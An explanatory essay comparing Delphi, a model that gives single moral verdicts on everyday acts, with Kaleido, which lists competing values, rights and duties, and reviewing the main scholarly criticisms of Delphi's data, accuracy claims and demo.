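# From Delphi's single moral verdicts to models that list competing values: what the change fixes and what it leaves

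## What is the difference between giving a moral verdict and listing considerations?

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington have built two AI systems that respond to short descriptions of everyday acts. Delphi, which they put online in October 2021, gave one moral judgment per act, such as "it's good" or "it's rude". Kaleido, which followed in September 2023, lists values, rights and duties that bear on the act and marks whether each supports or opposes it. In the two years between, Delphi drew public ridicule and much scholarly criticism, and some critics rejected the idea of a machine that makes moral judgments.

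A single-verdict model returns one moral judgment for each situation, as Delphi does. A consideration is a reason for or against an act, such as a duty or a value like honesty. A consideration-generating model, such as Kaleido, produces a set of these reasons as its main output.

### One lie, two kinds of answer

Most people have at some point told a kind lie to a friend who asked for their opinion of something she had made, because their honest opinion would have hurt her.

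Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, where they use nearly this case to explain why general moral principles are hard to program into a machine. Judging "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" requires weighing a norm against lying and a norm against hurting the people one loves. Delphi's answer consists of a class label, which is positive, negative or "discretionary" (the choice is up to the individual), and a short phrase, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" or "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". For the lie, an answer in this form would be "it's wrong", or perhaps "it's okay", and would not mention either norm.

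The paper behind Kaleido takes the lie as its worked example. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, split the job into four tasks and print what goes in and what comes out for each:

| Question about the lie | Consideration | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Which considerations bear on it? | (none given) | Honesty; friend's well-being |
| Does this one bear on it? | Honesty | Yes |
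| Does this one bear on it? | Economic well-being | No |
| Which way does it point? | Honesty | Opposes |
| Which way does it point? | Friend's well-being | Supports |
| How does it relate to the act? | Honesty | Someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth, even at the cost of hurt feelings |

Relevance here means whether, or how strongly, a consideration bears on the act. Valence means whether the consideration supports the act, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. Sorensen and colleagues also sort considerations into values, duties, and rights. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, duties are what people owe to others, and rights are claims that people have against others. The lie could plausibly involve the value of honesty, a duty not to deceive, and the friend's right to an honest answer.

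The worked example gives no verdict. It lists honesty as a reason against the lie and the friend's well-being as a reason for it, but someone who wants to know whether to tell the lie still has to decide which matters more in this case.

A reader can't tell from the verdict "it's okay" whether honesty counted for a little or for nothing. Nor can a reader work out the verdict from the list, because it depends on weights that the list leaves out. Two people could accept every line of the table and still disagree about whether the lie is okay. Sorensen and colleagues write more generally that people in the same situation may choose differently because they value different things, or because they value the same things to different degrees.

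The contrast isn't sharp, though, because each line about relevance or valence is itself a one-word judgment on a smaller question than "is this act wrong?", and that judgment can be wrong. In one sample output from Sorensen and colleagues, Kaleido marked a duty to follow traffic laws as opposing "driving at the maximum speed of the road", which most people would take to mean driving at the legal limit. A reader can at least spot that line in the list and discount it, which isn't possible with a bare "it's bad".

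### The common machinery

Delphi and Kaleido are both language models. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is, and it writes by repeatedly picking a probable next word. Developers first train such a model on a very large amount of ordinary text. Both systems start from a version of T5, a family of language models from Google, which their developers then trained further on examples of each system's task.

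This further round is supervised training, which means training on examples that already carry the right answer, or at any rate the answer that someone has decided to count as right. For Delphi an example is a pair: a description of a situation, *s*, and a judgment, *j*, that goes back to a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks on an online platform). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, bit by bit, so that the recorded judgment becomes more probable given the situation. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an early and detailed critique of Delphi, write down what they presume the objective to be. Over all the pairs in the training data, the procedure makes this sum as large as possible:

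Σ log p(*jₙ* | *sₙ*)

Here p(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to judgment *j* for situation *s*. A model that does well on this measure, including on new cases, imitates the people who supplied the judgments, and Talat and colleagues argue that nobody should expect it to do more. Suppose seven in ten of those people call the lie wrong and three call it acceptable. A good imitation would give "it's wrong" a probability of about 0.7. If the system prints only its most probable answer, the reader sees "it's wrong" and doesn't learn that three in ten people found the lie acceptable.

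A classifier is a model that picks its answer from a fixed set of options. Delphi is partly a classifier, with three classes to choose from. Kaleido also acts as one when it answers yes or no about relevance, or when it chooses among "supports", "opposes" and "either". Unlike Delphi's, Kaleido's training answers came from GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, and human annotators checked a sample.

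### Value pluralism, and two views that resemble it

Kaleido's design rests on value pluralism, the view in moral philosophy that there are several basic values which cannot all be reduced to one. Its rival, monism, holds that there is only one basic value. A monist who thinks that only well-being matters can still care about honesty, because trust makes lives go better, but she judges the lie by whether it does more good than harm. A pluralist thinks that honesty and the friend's feelings each count in their own right, and that there need not be a common unit for adding them up.

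Sorensen and colleagues distinguish value pluralism from relativism and political pluralism. Relativism holds that no moral system is more correct than another, so if one community condemns a lie and another accepts it, a relativist concludes that neither has the more correct view. A value pluralist can disagree. She can hold that honesty and kindness are both real values and still say that a person who lies whenever it is convenient is wrong. Political pluralism is the view that diversity benefits a democracy and that diverse groups ought to share power, which doesn't help anyone judge a particular lie.

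The Kaleido paper takes no hard stance on any of these, and it defines value pluralism in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, it is the view that several correct values can be in tension. In the introduction, it is the view that different values can lead to different decisions, which may be equally valid. The second definition is stronger, because two values can conflict in a case where one decision is still better.

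The word "pluralism" can also blur the difference between a conflict of reasons and a disagreement between people. One person can feel torn between honesty and kindness. In the invented seven-to-three split above, ten people disagree with each other, though all of them may feel the pull of both values. A list that reads "honesty opposes, friend's well-being supports" shows the conflict of reasons but not how many people hold each view.

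### Reporting a judgment and making one

A descriptive claim, such as "most Americans think a kind lie to a friend is fine", is about what people judge right, while a normative claim, such as "a kind lie to a friend is fine", is about what is right. A survey could establish the descriptive claim, which could be true even if most Americans were mistaken about kind lies.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive. They write that they set out to model human moral common sense, not to say how people or machines ought to act. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that produces moral judgments about whatever situation anyone types in is making normative claims, whatever its builders intended. Delphi's judgments are also harder to read as descriptions because they don't begin with "most people think". Kaleido's output can also be read in two ways. "Honesty opposes" could mean that people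 who care about honesty would object to the lie, or that honesty really does count against it.

### From crowdsourced judgments to graded reasoning

Delphi learned to give single answers from data that already contained competing considerations. In 2020 and 2021, several research groups had published collections of everyday moral situations with judgments from crowdworkers, often using material from the discussion site Reddit. These collections included ETHICS, Scruples and Moral Stories. Most of Delphi's training examples came from another collection, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which holds 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. Forbes and colleagues asked workers for one to five rules per situation, and the rules could conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the paper gives four rules, including that it is unacceptable to injure a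 person and that it is OK to want revenge.

Jiang and colleagues released the Delphi paper and a public demo in October 2021. Talat and colleagues posted their critique the next month and published a revised version in 2022. By the time Jiang and colleagues revised their paper, also in 2022, the public had sent the demo more than four million queries. The 31,000 situations in Kaleido's training data come from those queries.

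The work on lists overlapped with the work on verdicts rather than replacing it. Five of Kaleido's thirteen authors had also co-written the Delphi paper, and three of those five (Jena Hwang, Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi) had worked on Social Chemistry as well. In December 2023, three months after the Kaleido paper, *Nature Machine Intelligence* received a new account of Delphi by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, who now included Kaleido's first author, Taylor Sorensen. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in 2025, describes Delphi more narrowly than before, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of participants in the United States. The paper still cites the protective lie as a case of competing norms, and Delphi still returns one judgment at a time.

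*MoReBench* (October 2025) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that grades a model's reasoning and not the side it takes. It counts Delphi among earlier work that looked at what AI systems decide and not at how they decide it. For 1,000 scenarios, experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, each with a weight between −3 and +3. The largest share, about 39 percent, concerns whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions. In one scenario, which closely resembles the lie, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the guest wonders whether to force it down.

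A test like this would be of little use if its criteria favoured one conclusion, so *MoReBench* compared the scores of high-quality arguments that two groups of experts wrote for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a statistically significant difference. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that reasoning can be good on either side of a dilemma. The models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, are general language models that handle moral questions among many other tasks.

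Four years after Delphi, researchers were studying a whole train of reasoning instead of a phrase like "it's rude". Critics had complained about many things, from Delphi's sensitivity to wording to the absence of anyone who would answer for its mistakes, and these complaints may not all have been about the format. Which of them does a list of considerations remove?

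## How did Delphi turn a sentence into one moral judgment?

The data behind Delphi included reasons and conflicting rules that its answers leave out. Much of this material was lost before training began, and some was lost only when the system printed an answer.

### Building the Norm Bank

For the first version of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues reused crowdworkers' judgments from existing collections and gathered no new ones. They kept the judgments unchanged but rewrote the items as questions and answers. The result, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million examples. Nearly all of them come from Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts that workers had marked for prejudice.

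| Source | Examples | What Delphi's examples keep | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | An action, its situation, a class and a short judgment | Moral foundations involved, cultural pressure, legality |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | An action, often with its situation and intention, marked good or bad | The norm that the action follows or breaks, and its consequences |
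| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | The act of posting something, marked bad if the post is offensive or lewd | The stereotype that the post implies |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | A short everyday scenario, marked right or wrong | Longer scenarios, and sections on particular moral theories |

Each of Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb yielded about five examples. A rule combines a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Templates turned the action into several inputs. One rule produced "Change plans if there's a good reason", the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", and a version of each that included the situation (someone is annoyed by spontaneous changes of plan). All four inputs have the answer "It's okay".

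The rules also produced 478,000 statements to accept or reject. A partly automatic procedure turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for which the right answer is "no, it is kind". The team also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that Delphi's judgments would depend less on it. The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments.

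Moral Stories shows most clearly how a reason gets lost. Its workers started from a norm and wrote one action that follows it, one that breaks it, and the consequences of each. In one of Delphi's examples, Mike has failed a big test and goes to a boxing gym to release his frustration, and the answer is "It's fine". The example omits the norm that made this the good action in its story. Delphi's team, not a worker, derived the phrase "It's fine" from the class label. The team also derived the phrases for Social Bias Frames and ETHICS from class labels, drawing them from a handwritten list. These three collections supply about a sixth of the examples that require a judgment on an act, and in them the choice between "it's fine" and "it's good" carries little information.

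Disagreement gets lost in a different way. ETHICS uses deliberately uncontroversial scenarios and avoids subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment. Social Chemistry does contain conflict, but the Norm Bank turns each rule into separate examples. For instance, the rules about punching a friend who stole are that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. The templates would turn the first into a question about injuring people and the second into a question about wanting revenge. Both could include the theft as background, but neither would mention the other rule.

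The workers were mainly educated white Americans, and they judged actions ranging from cruelty to bad table manners. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend this range by citing moral psychology research that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. As a result, "it's rude" and "it's wrong" fall into the same negative class.

### From T5 to Delphi

Delphi starts from the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Three members of the Delphi team and another colleague had already trained this model further on six collections of common-sense questions to make Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on Unicorn because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin depends on what would happen to the child.

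Starting from Unicorn mattered little. When the team trained plain T5 on the Norm Bank instead, accuracy at separating negative judgments from the rest fell only from 93.5 to 93.3 percent. The amount of moral data also mattered less than one might expect. A model trained on 0.1 percent of the examples, about 1,400, reached 86.9 percent accuracy, against 93.2 percent with the full set. Because so few short examples probably couldn't teach everyday morality from nothing, T5 had plausibly already learned much of it from ordinary text, and the examples mostly taught it to express this in the required form.

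Variety in the examples helped more. Acts without context, such as "speaking", make up about 7 percent of the training data, and a model trained only on those reached 87.1 percent. A model trained on a set one seventh that size, which also included acts in context such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7 percent.

The finished system has two main modes. In free-form mode, the user describes an act or asks about one, and Delphi gives one of the three classes with a short phrase. In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi gives a class for agreement or disagreement with a phrase such as "no, women can".

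Jiang and colleagues also trained Delphi to compare two acts and name the more acceptable one, using about 24,000 pairs from Scruples. It rated "stabbing a cheeseburger" more acceptable than "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", for example, and was correct 77.8 percent of the time. The team moved this comparison mode to an appendix because comparison was not Delphi's intended use. This mode is the closest Delphi comes to weighing anything, but it compares two acts, not the reasons for and against a single act.

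### What the training objective teaches

Training a model like T5 on question-and-answer pairs normally means making this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(*jₙ* | *sₙ*)

This is the sum that Talat and colleagues wrote, with its sign reversed. Each example adds a penalty that rises as the model gives a lower probability to the worker's recorded judgment. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

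Suppose again that seven of ten workers call the kind lie wrong and three call it okay. If the model gives "wrong" the probability *p*, these ten examples contribute −7 log *p* − 3 log(1 − *p*) to the loss. This is smallest when 7/*p* = 3/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.7. That 0.7 is the predicted probability that the next worker would write "wrong", and it would be the same even if all seven were mistaken about lying.

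This result is less exact with real data. Many sentences have only one recorded judgment, so the model has to estimate the proportions from similar sentences. Different phrases for the same view also count as different answers. If four of the seven critics write "it's wrong" and three write "it's bad", the best forecast gives 0.4 to "it's wrong", 0.3 to "it's bad" and 0.3 to "it's okay". Someone who saw only the 0.4 might think that most people don't consider the lie wrong, when seven in ten do.

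The loss also contains no term for why a judgment is correct. Two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one predicts "it's wrong" because it tracks harm and the other because certain words tend to appear next to that phrase.

Training doesn't completely erase disagreement, because the model still has a probability for each class. Jiang and colleagues used these probabilities in a story-writing experiment. Another language model proposed five possible next sentences, Delphi scored the story so far with each one added, and the team subtracted the negative score from the positive one to find the most acceptable sentence. A person who asks Delphi about a lie sees only a class and a phrase, not the probabilities. The team could have shown these without retraining the model, but the probabilities may not have matched real divisions of opinion well. The story experiment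 needed a rule for cases where several candidates scored above 0.999, which suggests that the scores were often near the extremes.

### What the 92.8 percent measures

Delphi's best-known result is an accuracy of 92.8 percent on examples kept out of training. To measure this, the team took 1,000 examples for each of the two main modes and asked three crowdworkers per example whether Delphi's phrase was a plausible judgment. The majority decided, so an answer that two workers accepted counted as much as one that all three accepted.

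"Plausible" is also a fairly low standard when people disagree. For the kind lie, both "it's wrong" and "it's okay" might meet it.

The comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues set the 92.8 percent beside 60.2 percent for GPT-3, but the two figures come from different measures:

| Measure (percent correct) | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples |
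|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases judged by people, both modes | 92.8 | not measured | 82.8 |
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4 | 41.7 | 49.9 |
| Free-form, two classes | 93.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no, two classes | 98.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 |

The 60.2 percent is the average of 52.3 and 68.1, both from automatic comparison with the recorded class. In the like-for-like comparison, where people judged the phrases of both systems, Delphi scored 92.8 percent and GPT-3 scored 82.8. GPT-3 had seen only 30 examples in its prompt (the text given to it along with the question), while Delphi had trained on nearly 1.4 million.

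The two-class scores merge "positive" with "discretionary". Jiang and colleagues explain that the boundary between these classes is often unclear, as with eating apples, which is good but also up to the person. Merging them raises Delphi's free-form score from 80.4 to 93.5 percent, so about two thirds of its errors on the stricter measure were confusions between the two. A system that always gave the more common of the two remaining classes would already score 66.1 percent. Merging is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether Delphi condemns the right things. But "discretionary" is the only class that leaves the decision to the individual, and the merged score doesn't measure whether Delphi can tell it apart from approval.

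The 2025 paper also tests newer models without giving them examples. GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 percent and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent. These figures are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced both models several times. The scores mostly measured how well a general model could guess the labels chosen by particular groups of workers, a task Delphi was specially trained to do.

### Changing the context

Delphi's most impressive results concern small changes to a sentence. "Killing a bear" gets "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" gets "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" gets "it's wrong" again. A system that only counted nice words like "child" would probably have approved of both reasons. In another series, Delphi judges throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude.

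To test this more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding or changing the context of simple acts. For example, both Delphi and GPT-3 disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi changed its answer when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was right in 88.7 percent of the cases. The paper reports a lead of 16.1 points over GPT-3, based on the version given 30 examples. GPT-3 did better on this test with only three examples, scoring 75.4 percent, which would reduce the lead to 13.3 points.

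The 2025 paper also reports that added context shifted Delphi's judgment in the same direction as people's in every case, and that the size of the shift matched in 74.5 percent of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi did more than recall stored verdicts. However, the situations came from the team itself, and soon after the demo opened, the public found additions that led Delphi to badly wrong judgments.

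Delphi's answer about saving the child doesn't mention the child's life. A reader can work out that the child's life made the difference only by asking about the bear in several ways and comparing the answers.

### The argument from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for training Delphi on many small verdicts instead of giving it a few good principles. Language models of the time could not reliably apply abstract rules to messy situations, especially when the rules conflicted. People also have not agreed on the principles of morality, so a team that programmed some in would be imposing its own.

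Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls as a precedent. As they describe it, Rawls imagined in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) presenting many moral cases to many different people and looking for patterns in their judgments. Patterns that many people share would be less likely to reflect one person's quirks or biases. A careful theorist could then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and apply them to new cases. Rawls never carried this out, but Jiang and colleagues argue that crowdsourcing and machine learning make it possible to gather judgments and search for patterns on a large scale.

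The Delphi paper adds that the method doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. If they do, pooling judgments may bring us closer to them, much as the average of many guesses about the marbles in a jar can beat a single guess. If morality is a human construction, the pooled judgments describe what people have constructed. But the marble comparison holds only if errors mostly cancel out, and a prejudice the whole crowd shares won't. The paper accepts this limit, noting that Rawls later argued for working "from both ends", with principles of justice correcting common opinion. It presents Delphi as only a start from the common-opinion end.

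The claim to neutrality also has limits, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that some value-laden choices were inevitable. For instance, the team included Social Bias Frames because it wanted less racism and sexism in the answers. Learning from examples probably reduced the researchers' influence over individual verdicts, but they still decided which examples to include.

A larger gap between Delphi and Rawls's procedure, on which it is modeled, is that Delphi produces no explications. Rawls's procedure turns many judgments into stated principles that other people can read and dispute. Delphi skips this step, where reasons would have appeared, and goes straight from judgments to predictions. Whatever patterns it has found remain in its 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, since their open questions include whether such a system could report a spread of conflicting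 moral opinions and whether it could explain its judgments.

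## What did critics object to in Delphi?

### The demo of October 2021

Jiang and colleagues opened their demo, Ask Delphi, to the public on 14 October 2021, the day they released their paper. Visitors could type in almost any situation, read Delphi's judgment, and share it on Twitter through a link beside the answer. Many of the answers they shared were bad, and on 20 October The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) described a series of them.

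Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable when a user added "if it makes everyone happy". It rated "drunk driving" as wrong, but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as acceptable. Added words could also turn a favorable verdict into an unfavorable one. For example, Delphi rated making pancakes as fine, but making pancakes "without apologizing" as rude.

Delphi also gave racist and homophobic answers without any such trick. It called a white supremacist slogan "good", and in the mode that compares two acts, it rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) used the words "Super Racist" in its headline.

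In an essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan recount that Delphi's team added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. The team also took the comparison mode offline and added filters against racist and sexist answers. By version 1.0.4 some of the worst answers had gone, though the terms of use still included a warning that Delphi could produce offensive ones. In a blog post, the researchers conceded mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people tried to expose Delphi's limits.

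The shared answers don't show how often Delphi went wrong, because people looked for failures and shared the worst. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that Delphi agreed with human judgments 92.1 percent of the time in the laboratory and a little over 80 percent in public use. These figures are only a rough guide to how often it went wrong, and some of the public's questions were deliberate traps.

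Some critics would have objected to Delphi even if it had made no errors. The AI researcher Mike Cook wrote that there is "no possible 'working' version of this", as quoted in *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, an AI Weirdness blog post about the demo. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the revised and peer-reviewed version of their critique. Most of the eight objections below are theirs. The objection about wording comes mainly from users and journalists, and the best evidence about whose judgments Delphi reflects comes from a later study.

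### Wording

Two descriptions of the same act should get the same moral judgment, but Delphi often gave them different ones. It called "having an abortion" okay and "aborting a baby" murder. Jiang and colleagues report further cases in their revised paper. Delphi judged practising drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and torturing a cat cruel when done in secret but okay "if others don't see it".

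The drums example is a clearer failure than the abortion example. Someone who writes "aborting a baby" has already taken a side on what a fetus is, so a human listener might also take it as a different question. The Verge concluded that Delphi mostly repeated users' own biases back to them while appearing to have a machine's objectivity.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found that Delphi contradicted itself. It disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society, and also with the statement that such an action may be wrong, though one of the two must be true.

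Jiang and colleagues accept this objection and explain that systems of this kind usually have no specific mechanism to keep their answers consistent. Fraser and colleagues quote an earlier critic's reply to the defence that people are inconsistent too: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Delphi's lapses reached everyone who typed the same words, while one person's lapse affects the few people who ask her for advice.

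A repaired model has to respond only to the differences in wording that matter morally. Making it less sensitive to wording in general could lose many of Delphi's best answers, which came from the same sensitivity. For instance, Delphi labeled ignoring an urgent phone call "rude" but labeled ignoring a call "when you can't speak at the moment" "okay".

### Missing context

Delphi judges a situation from a snippet of text. Talat and colleagues object that the snippet leaves out most of what a person in that situation would know. For example, "Stealing money if you are bored" omits who steals, from whom, and how much. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them as text.

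The description of an act may also be ambiguous. Talat and colleagues point out that in "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of Delphi's showcase examples, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

An example from Allen and Karlan illustrates the problem well, although they use it to suggest that Delphi favours the rich. Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. A sensible answer for the middle two amounts depends on how much money the parents have, which the question doesn't mention.

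The best reply available to Jiang and colleagues is that Delphi changes its judgment when users add context, as it did with the bear and the child. But this helps only if the user thinks to add the relevant details, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine in advance which details a moral decision requires. A friend who hears about the presents can ask what the parents earn, but Delphi can only give a judgment. Advice columnists can give useful moral advice from short letters, but they can also write "it depends on whether you can afford it". Jiang and colleagues list moving beyond short snippets among their open problems.

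### Mixed kinds of judgment

Talat and colleagues argue that a collection of answers like Delphi's is not a description of morality, because it mixes several kinds of judgment. Delphi used "you shouldn't" or similar phrases for moral rules, health warnings, religious prohibitions and points of manners. Its verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", though the drinker does nothing unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee "if you're Mormon" and to drinking coffee "if you're pregnant". The first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a medical concern.

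The critics trace part of the problem to ordinary language, which uses the same sentence for different kinds of question. Someone who asks "Should I do my homework?" may be asking about what they want, what would serve their goals, or what the rules require, and only the last of these could be an ethical question.

Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on 16 short stories about people who break social conventions, such as a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people aged 18 to 40 had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong, including the ketchup, and put none of them in the "discretionary" class, which is meant for such cases.

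Delphi's developers reply that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This answers only part of the objection. It may excuse Delphi for treating rudeness as a moral matter, but some cases can be clear even if the boundary is blurred. The defence doesn't cover the soy milk case, because drinking it breaks no social convention and harms nobody but the drinker. It doesn't explain the ketchup case either, since the people in the earlier study had little trouble telling strange behaviour from wrong behaviour.

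### Averaging

Talat and colleagues argue that it is a category error to expect averaging to work for moral judgments as it did in a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox. Anyone can check the ox's weight on a scale, but nobody can check a moral judgment this way, so nothing shows that the average is closer to the truth than any single view.

Critics call the result of training on many people's moral judgments "the tyranny of the mean". Delphi actually prints its most probable answer, which is closer to a majority vote than to a mean. The critics' example is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgments from those places could learn the prejudice and present it as common sense.

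Critics also objected that a system that treats the prevailing moral view as correct gives dissenters no part in changing it. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". Many people defended slavery in the nineteenth century, and many condemned homosexuality in the twentieth. Those views changed because some people argued against the majority.

Jiang and colleagues accept that principles of justice have to correct shared prejudice, and they add that anyone who builds such a model has to keep updating it as societies change. Talat and colleagues had argued that building one ethical framework out of conflicting judgments amounts to wanting a framework that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues call this argument a philosophical mistake, because only the finished principles have to be consistent. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them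 until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium.

Jiang and colleagues are right about the method, but their reply doesn't defend Delphi, because Delphi doesn't use that method. They concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require. A philosopher who drops an intuition can say which principle it conflicted with, whereas Delphi passes over a minority judgment only because fewer people in its data made it. Updating Delphi with new data has a similar weakness, because the data would record a change of opinion only after it had happened.

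### Whose judgments

Delphi reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its data, who were mostly white Americans. In the first version of their critique, Talat and colleagues counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in the original Delphi paper but found no evidence that the labellers were of different ages, genders and backgrounds. Many of the situations in the data came from Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population.

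Fraser and colleagues tried to find out which moral outlook this had produced. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use on people:

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Weight given to individual freedom, community and religion | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Weight given to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
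| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Equal concern for everyone; willingness to harm some people for a greater good | Full agreement with equal concern; no agreement with harming some for the good of others |

This pattern resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who had probably provided most of the judgments.

The evidence is only suggestive. Delphi agreed with every concrete statement in the second part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so the researchers had to score how firmly it rejected milder opposites such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". Some of its answers also didn't fit the pattern. People who base their ethics on autonomy rarely condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Delphi condemned all five stories of this kind. It also accepted pulling a switch to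 divert a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, although it rejected every questionnaire item about harming some people to save others.

Delphi gave single verdicts even on questions that divide the public, such as abortion. The early demo answered "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and version 1.0.4 answered "it's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it to be illegal. With either answer, Delphi dismissed the views of tens of millions of people. It could also treat groups unequally on the same question. In January 2022, Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reported that Delphi found it okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist, but wrong to tell a Muslim.

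Jiang and colleagues largely conceded this objection in 2025, when they described Delphi more narrowly. In the same paper, they report that Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean. They had written in their 2022 paper that no system can represent every viewpoint at once, which is true. The narrower description is more honest, but few users will read the paper it appears in, so someone who sees "it's acceptable" on the screen still doesn't learn who accepts it.

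### Description or prescription

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi makes normative claims because moral judgments are normative. To call an act wrong is to rank a world without it above a world with it, which is a claim about how things ought to be. If Delphi's makers only wanted to describe opinion, they should have compared it with tools that social scientists already use, such as surveys. Talat and colleagues also point to the original paper's phrase "moral textbook" for machines, which suggests teaching morality rather than describing opinion.

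Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, in which social scientists have asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981. The survey reports the most common answers by country, and nobody assumes that the social scientists endorse them. Jiang and colleagues argue that Delphi's outputs can be read in the same way, and that claiming people should follow the dominant opinion would require a further argument, which they don't offer. In the 2025 paper, they say they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it.

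This shows that one can gather moral opinions without preaching. But a survey reports how many people gave each answer and where they live, while Delphi prints only a verdict such as "it's wrong". The Allen Institute (AI2, 2021) added to the problem that December, when its newsletter described Delphi as capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation.

Talat and colleagues probably overstate their case when they say that giving a moral judgment is normative regardless of context. An actor can say "it's wrong" on stage without condemning anyone, and a user who fully understood Delphi could read its answer as a forecast. Talat and colleagues admit, however, that most people risk reading an intention into text a model produces.

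Rewording the output as "most US crowdworkers would call this wrong" would answer much of the objection. But it wouldn't resolve a difficulty that Fraser and colleagues raise: even if we knew that 70 percent of people think an act right and 30 percent think it wrong, we still wouldn't know what a machine should do. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large online study of dilemmas for self-driving cars, most participants preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. Fraser and colleagues accept that people have this preference but deny that anyone should program it into a car.

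### No contestable reasons

Talat and colleagues see ethics as something people do together, by arguing, objecting and revising what they accept. To take part, people need to know which norms are being applied and have some way to challenge them. Delphi provides neither. Someone who disagrees with "it's murder" can't find a premise to dispute, and when an update changed that answer to "it's acceptable", Delphi gave no argument for the new answer either. This would matter more in a system that makes decisions. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but they can't do so on principled grounds if the moral judgment is hidden inside the system.

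Liwei Jiang, a co-author of Delphi, told GeekWire, "We don't actually know why it's predicting stuff". Yejin Choi, who led the project, said in the same interview that human intuition is also a gut feeling and that people often rationalise their judgments afterwards. She suggested that researchers could partly explain Delphi's answers by pointing to similar examples in the Norm Bank.

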